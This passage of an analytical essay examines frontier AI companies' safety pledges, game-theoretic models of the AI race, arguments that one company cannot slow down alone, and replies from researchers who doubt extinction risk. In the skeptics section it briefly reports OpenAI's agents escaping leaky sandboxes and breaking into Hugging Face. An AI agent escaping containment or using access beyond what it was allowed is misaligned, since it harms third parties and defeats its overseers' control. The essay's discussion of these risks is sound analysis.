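The promise to give evaluators access is the oldest of these and the easiest to check. In September, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would see much the same systems and data as its internal risk teams. Amodei wrote on 30 November that embedded evaluators had started work.

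The best public evidence of what outside evaluators can do at Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could speed up other AI developers.

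That is a reasonable concern, and a careless report could make the race worse. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether its own findings depended on it. Still, readers must take METR's word for much of the reasoning. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Other experts can't help resolve that uncertainty without seeing the evidence. Anthropic has done a lot to give evaluators access, but much less to let them publish what they find.

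OpenAI will find it harder to keep its promise convincingly after dismissing Tomek Korbak in October. Korbak says the company dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's November essay contained the first pledges with specific numbers. He proposed a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic itself will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

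Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about existential risk, was scathing about the 14 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Häggström supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, or 12 weeks. The true delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's staff could continue the research with older models during each wait. Amodei had written that an extra year or two would make a large difference. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and six of those would take 12 to 18 months. His proposed law is therefore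 roughly in line with his stated beliefs, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is not. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

The six-week delay is more substantial, since it holds up Anthropic's main product. It also counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from Anthropic's share-offering document, that the company won't slow down on its own. Investors do not seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But Kaplan's objection to limits based on loss applies to the delay too, because a company that delays pretraining can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

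Most of the pledges are too recent for anyone to say whether the companies have kept them:

| Pledge | Position on 5 December 2026 | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Evaluators have started work, and METR has published one heavily redacted assessment | Permanent teams from several organisations that can report incidents and broken promises without Anthropic's approval |
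| OpenAI: similar access | Altman promised it in September | Evaluators in place, a published report and staff who can speak to them safely |
| OpenAI: resume training only with better safeguards | Training resumed on 1 October with new controls | Outside confirmation that the controls work |
| Anthropic: a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next | Announced on 30 November | Evaluators' confirmation that Anthropic waited, and longer waits later |
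| Anthropic: at least six weeks' delay to pretraining | Due to run until January | No equivalent run under another name, and no matching increase in other training |
| OpenAI: agreed limits on superintelligence | Both companies have published figures but have not agreed on a limit | A number fixed in advance, and a model that a company holds back because of it |

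## The argument that one company cannot slow down alone

Insiders who accept that AI is dangerous usually explain their companies' pace by pointing to their competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

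Some insiders say that slowing down alone would be pointless because rivals would carry on, while others say it would do harm because less careful companies would take the lead. Anthropic has made both arguments. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company argued that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed. It wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic also wrote in its safety framework, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

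### A race in which everyone knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of the problem. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

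A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It improves as *μ* rises, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting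 safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
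| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger in all of these cases except when *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. Information is harmful because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader can be careful only if it is well ahead.

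Every team in this model knows the odds exactly, and the race can still end in disaster. People could therefore understand a risk, hide nothing and still fail to prevent it, which is what insiders say is happening. But the result depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing, which the model represents as *e*. For two teams whose capabilities are public, the chance of disaster falls from 42% at *e* = 1 to 5% at *e* = 0.1. An executive who says that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's success is describing a low *e*, and the model predicts that such a person would behave much less recklessly.

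### A worked example with two companies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If one races while the other slows down, the first wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets 10. If both make the same choice, they share the market and get 50 each. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down and 20% if either races. A catastrophe destroys the prize and adds a loss of *L*, which represents how much the company's leaders care about the harm beyond their lost business.

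If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, a company can expect (1 − *p*) × prize − *p* × *L*:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 47.5 − 0.05*L* | 8 − 0.2*L* |
| Company races | 80 − 0.2*L* | 40 − 0.2*L* |

Leaders who care only about the business have an *L* of 0. They do better by racing whatever the rival does, getting 80 instead of 47.5 if the rival slows down and 40 instead of 8 if it races. But if both companies race, they get 40 each, when they could have had 47.5 each by slowing down together. With *L* at 0, the example is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios calls the real situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

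Once *L* is above about 217, a little more than twice the value of winning, a company does better by slowing if its rival slows too. Neither company would then want to cheat on a joint slowdown, but each would still need assurance that the other will slow. In this example, companies that think the end of humanity is more than about twice as bad as winning the market is good are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. They could keep an agreement without the threat of punishment, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

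If the rival races, racing is the best reply however large *L* is, because the risk is 20% either way. So the choice depends on how likely the rival is to slow down. At *L* = 300, a company should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 72% likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 21% at *L* = 1,000 and about 2% at *L* = 10,000. Leaders who fear a catastrophe more should therefore need less assurance that the rival will slow down.

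In the example so far, a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer instead raises the risk from 20% to 30%, a company whose rival is racing can expect 35 − 0.3*L* from racing and 8 − 0.2*L* from slowing down alone. Slowing down alone is then the better choice once *L* exceeds 270. If the second racer raises the risk only to 21%, *L* has to exceed 3,150.

The defence therefore depends on how much one company's restraint would lower the total risk. Leaders who fear extinction enough can justify racing only if they believe that slowing down alone would barely change the danger or would increase it, because lost sales would not be a good enough reason.

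### How much one company's restraint might achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this argument for three identical companies. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company spends half its computing power on making AI more capable, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that bound all three would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

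If only one company follows the rule, the other two reduce the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan rightly stresses that this is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it would still be very large. Someone who accepted these figures and cared about survival could not call slowing down alone pointless.

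The companies in Gan's model race anyway because they care only about their own commercial stakes. Each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and slowing down lowers its chance of winning. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together.

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up when one company changes its speed only slightly. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. Since its companies are identical, it can't show what happens when a careless one takes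 the lead from a careful one.

In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-maximising companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a catastrophe becomes possible when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it. The outcome depends on how dangerous this is:

- When the danger is low, the companies race.
- In a middle range, they may settle into either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds.
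- When the danger is high, pacing can last but permanent racing can't. Even against a rival that never stops, a leader gains by holding back for a while.

"We can't slow down alone" is a good argument for insiders who call the danger moderate, but a weaker one for those who call it extreme.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can develop models unseen may build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models would let the rival notice sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made things worse, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Information is more useful when companies can react, because each can slow down knowing that it would soon see the other cheat.

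Even then, openness isn't enough without trust. *Racing to Ruin* allows for each company to suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a company would provide real assurance. Banks accept supervisors because governments require it. He expects that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and the skills of its staff, but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If he is right, rivals would have little reason to trust such an evaluator, and a law would provide better assurance than a company's invitation.

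In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. A careful company might therefore encourage care in others, although a rival that is losing may cut corners regardless. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than executives do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so isn't in a racer's own interest. A company that cites its rivals' speed as a fixed fact overlooks how its own choices affect that speed.

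### Whether a careful company should lead

The stronger defence is that the world is safer with a careful company at the front. Amodei gave his fullest recent version of this argument in November 2026. He says his "race to the top" means setting an example that rivals feel pressure to copy, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept a job to name that practice to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

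This is a better argument than "somebody else would do it anyway" because it makes a claim about total risk that could be false. Amodei also admits its main difficulty, which is that the approach works best for the leading company, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best available practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but says the effect is weaker. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

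The disagreement is about whether a careful company reduces risk more by competing than the extra competition increases it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk is 30% if a careless company leads and 20% if a careful one does, and that competing gives the careful company an even chance of leading. Competing then lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. But if the extra competition makes everybody hurry, and this adds more than 5 percentage points, the world would have been safer without the careful company. Amodei's evidence is about the benefit. He doesn't measure the added risk, which would be hard to do because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

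Another objection is that every company can make the same argument about its rivals. OpenAI's founders believed it about Google, and by Jacob Coxon's account Anthropic's staff believe it about every other company. Each attempt to create a safer leader has also added a competitor. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied, an extra team increases the danger.

One of the companies may be right that it is more careful than the others, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. But outsiders should give little weight to a company's own belief that it is the careful one, since people at careless companies would probably believe it too. Independent comparisons are more useful. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. But the institute gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential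 safety. If that grade is fair, which of the two is ahead matters less than Anthropic suggests.

### Staff who expect to be replaced

Individual employees can reason in the same way. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an OpenAI researcher who thinks the company will probably destroy the world. OpenAI would carry on without the researcher, and Google would carry on even if OpenAI closed. Staying at least brings a salary of six or seven figures. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025 for joining the race after years of "dragging my feet". He said AI was coming whether he built it or not, and "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

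*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats this argument as only part of the explanation and puts more weight on how used to risk the field has become. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The paper also suggests that some insiders accept the arguments in the abstract but don't feel that they and their families could die. If so, they would be sincere when they state a high risk, and their failure to act on it would have little to do with competitors.

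Replaceability is a weaker moral argument for staying at an AI company than it seems. If somebody equally good would take a researcher's place, neither leaving nor staying does any good, and the only reasons left to stay are the salary and the interest of the work. A researcher who claims that staying makes the world safer has to be hard to replace in some respect. That is possible, because plenty of people can train models and fewer may be willing to object to a dangerous one. But such a researcher ought to be able to point to a decision that their objections changed.

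Replacing someone who leaves also tends to bring delay and a loss of skill, so the company rarely makes up for the departure completely. The new person may come from another AI company, which then has its own vacancy. One departure surely has a tiny effect on the risk of extinction, but the stakes are so large that a tiny effect can matter. If a resignation lowered that risk by one in ten million, it would save 800 lives on average among eight billion people. By the same arithmetic, staying can be the better choice, for example if the employee is a safety researcher whom the company would not replace.

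### Telling a reason from an excuse

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. That looks bad, but a company's speed can't show whether it sincerely believes its rivals keep it from slowing down or is using them as an excuse.

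Precautions that barely slow a company down are more informative, because competition is not a good reason to skip them. A company can follow its own review procedures and let safety staff speak to evaluators without losing the race. If it refuses to do even this, competition is probably not what is stopping it.

Support for binding rules is another good test, and Anthropic does fairly well on it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time for binding regulation beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. Karpf objects that Amodei asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to run the tests Anthropic already runs. A sincere company might well ask for those rules too, so Anthropic would be more convincing if it also supported rules that hurt it more than its rivals.

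A company that races only because competition forces it to should become safer as its lead grows, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was ahead in the race and still did not delay going public. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next training run counts in its favour. So might its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If Anthropic pulls further ahead and the wait stays at 14 days, competition will be a poor explanation for not extending it.

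Reasons that people give only after making a decision deserve some suspicion. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that when OpenAI began, its researchers did not say they had to beat China. It argues that anyone who sincerely feared both a Chinese lead and a race would at least raise the possibility of a treaty. By that standard, Amodei's position has improved, since the plan he published in September 2026 includes agreements with authoritarian governments. A reason given later can still be a good one, because Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now than in 2015.

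In the worked example, companies that fear a catastrophe enough lack only assurance that their rivals will slow down too. The most direct test of the argument is therefore whether a company in that position tries to provide that assurance. It could publish the exact limit it would accept, name the rivals that would also have to accept it, and say how each could check the others. The offer would not bind the company if the rivals refused, so being unable to slow down alone is no reason to withhold it. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026 could become such an offer once one of them proposes a specific number. If the rivals then accepted and the company found a new reason to keep racing, outsiders could fairly conclude that the old reason had been an excuse.

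## How researchers who doubt the risks respond

The argument about competition matters only if there is a danger worth slowing down for. Many researchers doubt that there is, or doubt that insiders believe in it. These critics disagree with one another, though news reports tend to group them together. Yann LeCun thinks insiders are sincere but wrong. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change society profoundly, but only as fast as institutions can adapt. Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction serves the companies and hides harm they are already doing. Other critics say that nobody who expected a catastrophe would help to build one, which contradicts LeCun's view that insiders are sincere.

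### Sincere but mistaken

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes (isolated test environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called Dario Amodei "completely deluded".

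The doubters' best argument is that poor security can explain the incidents without assuming that any AI wanted power. If an agent escapes through a security flaw, the remedy is to fix the flaw. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) also rejects the idea of rogue AIs, but accepts that the systems pose risks.

But LeCun's description is close to what alignment researchers fear. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company. If the agents did only what they were asked, then the request didn't match what OpenAI wanted, as in Hinton's example of the AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. Better sandboxes would have stopped these agents, but their builders have to find the holes before the models do. That gets harder as models improve, and Claude Mythos has already found flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

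LeCun also faults the companies, but for doing too little about ordinary computer security rather than about extinction. He said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week.

Being wrong about the risks also doesn't excuse people who act against their own beliefs. An engineer who wrongly thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everybody, but stays for the salary, behaves just as badly as if the estimate were right. Gary Marcus, who calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd, still finds it terrifying that many insiders have found justifications for working on something they think is dangerous.

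Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. He objects that nobody has given a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile one would get from having a motive to killing every human, and he thinks people who predict this know very little about how wars work. This is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction by 2030, but it has less force against permanent loss of control, which also counts as existential risk and doesn't require killing everyone.

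LeCun is a researcher and also executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes as a Paris company building "world models" for industry. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun has long promoted them as an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. He therefore has a commercial reason to say that those companies exaggerate. His first piece of advice in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) is not to listen to chief executives, and the same caution applies to him as an executive chairman. But he held this view before he had the company. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

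### Executives who trust the market

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are the best-known executives who reject a slowdown. In July 2026, the same month as the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Semafor reports that he was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom".

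Zuckerberg went further on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", so companies already have a strong incentive to align their models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that he cited companies' "significant liability" for harm. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking its rivals to do the same. Huang told a conference the same day that companies should pause if their products aren't safe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

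KSEV Radio's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* sets out where the leaders stood that week. The last column below adds what each had at stake:

| Executive | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For, with government rules | His company was at or near the front and preparing to sell shares |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For, and says that pacing is "well worth this cost" | OpenAI had already paused some training |
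| Elon Musk, xAI | For | Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, though "the details need working through" | He proposes a standards body that the industry would probably fund |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against; each company should see to its own safety | Meta is trying to catch up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against, and against new laws | Nvidia sells the chips |

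Self-interest explains part of this split. Barmann (2026) says in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* that Zuckerberg doesn't want anything to hinder Meta as it catches up, and a chipmaker loses sales if its customers train fewer models. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, because Musk's xAI was also behind the leaders. Zuckerberg also doesn't speak for everyone at Meta, since the chief scientist of its AI division signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

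Zuckerberg is right that customers punish an agent that ignores their instructions. But the victim in July was Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers had no reason to notice a problem with their own agents. Customers also can't punish a fault that stays hidden until it is too late. Liability has a similar limit, because it penalizes a company only after the harm is done. Market forces are a reasonable answer to many risks of AI products, but a poor answer to existential risk. If Zuckerberg doesn't believe in that risk, he isn't concealing anything, but his argument is not a reason for anyone else to dismiss it.

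### Institutions that slow everything down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are academic researchers with no AI model to sell, though their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announces a non-profit of their own, STABL. In it, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

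They sort opinions by whether a view takes AI's potential seriously and whether it takes seriously the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects on society. They say that many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing professions and rules tend to take only the bottlenecks seriously. The researchers place themselves in the quadrant they call "missing" from the debate, which takes both seriously, though they acknowledge that they aren't alone in it.

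Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An AI might design new drugs very fast, but clinical trials take years, so superintelligence alone would not quickly cure most diseases. They see this as the starting point for work on making trials faster without making them less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI's dangers in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, though *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the original essay, they argue that organisations would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail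 long before it had much power.

These researchers most want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want alignment to be only one of many defences. Their best argument is that very capable models will probably remain widely available. A well-aligned model from Anthropic, or a pause at OpenAI, would not protect a hospital from criminals using somebody else's model. The hospital needs software without known security flaws and a way to keep treating patients when its computers fail.

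By this standard, an insider who worries only about whether superintelligence can be controlled may be neglecting something more useful. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos looks fairly good by the same standard. Philstar (2026) reported in June that only a small number of vetted organisations had the model, because of its hacking abilities. If those organisations used it to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers had a similar model, they were building resilience.

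The best reply is that bottlenecks mostly hold back people who follow the rules. A drug company waits for its trials to finish, but a criminal doesn't wait for permission, and OpenAI's agents didn't wait for anyone to trust them with access to Hugging Face. AI research is also unusual because a company can apply a new model to it the same day, without waiting for a regulator or customer. oliviahelens's post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI differs enough from earlier technologies to make alignment and governance urgent. It also suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

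Part of this disagreement is about measurable facts. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those results date from July 2026 at the latest, before the strongest models of the autumn came out, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly. If agents keep failing, insiders who expect AI to build its own successors within a year or so are too worried, but if agents start to succeed, the most important bottleneck inside the companies will be gone.

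Resilience and a slowdown are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing the pace of change can "buy valuable time", which would be useful for the preparations they recommend. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who also stress institutions, have less patience with the whole subject. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they trace talk of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its continuing influence on the debate "a scandal". That origin explains why people find the idea familiar, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is false.

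### Extinction as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings double as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Richard Seymour makes the charge more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says that insiders who issue such warnings mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

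The charge spread quickly in September, when many people called Evan Hubinger's post backing Jacob Coxon's warning "fear marketing". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The political left was divided. Two days before Jacobin's piece appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

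Marcus distinguishes what insiders intend from what their words achieve, while critics who make this charge often confuse the two. He thinks that many insiders mean what they say, but that a decade of such talk has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. This is more plausible than a plot, since it doesn't require anybody to lie. But Marcus gives no figures, and investment would have grown anyway as the models improved.

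LeCun is just as dismissive of the danger, but he thinks talking about it hurts the industry. He told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The shares Coxon gave up and the mild wording of Anthropic's share-offering document also fit poorly with the theory that the warnings are marketing.

### Lovely's evidence and its limits

The journalist Garrison Lovely examined a broader version of the charge in December 2024, namely that fear of extinction is the product of a Big Tech conspiracy. If the story served the industry, Lovely reasoned, its most powerful executives should be spreading it. Most were doing the opposite:

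- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence.
- Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018.
- Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television in 2023, called for regulation and did not answer the question.
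- Huang told a journalist in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

Lovely found only one current head of a giant technology firm, Musk, who said outright that AI posed an existential risk. Lovely also noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta had all fought SB 1047, the California safety bill. An employee at a leading AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

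One of Lovely's stories is relevant to Hinton's complaint about downplaying. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 with Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. The meeting doesn't show that he privately agreed with Musk, and his public answer two years later suggests that he didn't.

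Lovely's evidence is convincing against the charge that the whole industry promotes fear of extinction. It is weaker against the narrower charge that OpenAI and Anthropic do, which is what critics mostly mean. Those companies had to persuade investors to fund an unproven technology. Apple and Microsoft already had enormous businesses that alarm about AI could only damage, so their silence doesn't show that alarm was useless to a start-up.

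In a discussion of the piece, Lovely conceded that OpenAI was probably the biggest winner from hype. A reader argued that Altman's conduct fitted someone who had stressed extinction to win support and money, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. The reader doubted that the same was true of most people in the field. If the reader is right about Altman, then Altman exaggerated the danger at one time and understated it at another, so the same person can be guilty of both hype and downplaying.

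### Fear as a route to favourable rules

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Safety rules often have fixed costs that a rich company can pay and a small rival can't. Philstar reports that critics in the industry and the White House have accused Anthropic of using safety as cover for a strategy to slow its rivals.

The lobbying by three frontier companies against SB 1047 is weaker evidence against regulatory capture than Lovely suggests. The bill bound only developers of the largest models, so a company seeking an advantage over smaller rivals would also have opposed it. Such a company would favour a rule that kept newcomers out.

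AI companies disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The companies argued that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a model on the output of someone else's model.

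A crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. It would also be sensible if Amodei is right that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. His commercial interest and his stated fear are both reasons to support a crackdown, so we can't tell from his position which one motivates him. The same is true of his opponents, because hardly any company had to take a position on this issue that conflicted with its profits. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

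### Harms that are already here

Bender, Hanna and Gebru object to talk of extinction mainly because it draws attention away from other problems. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna, a sociologist, also works. None of them sells AI models. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two forms of the same hype. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites their paper among several that question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

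When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored harm that was already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (September 2026) made a similar complaint, arguing that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

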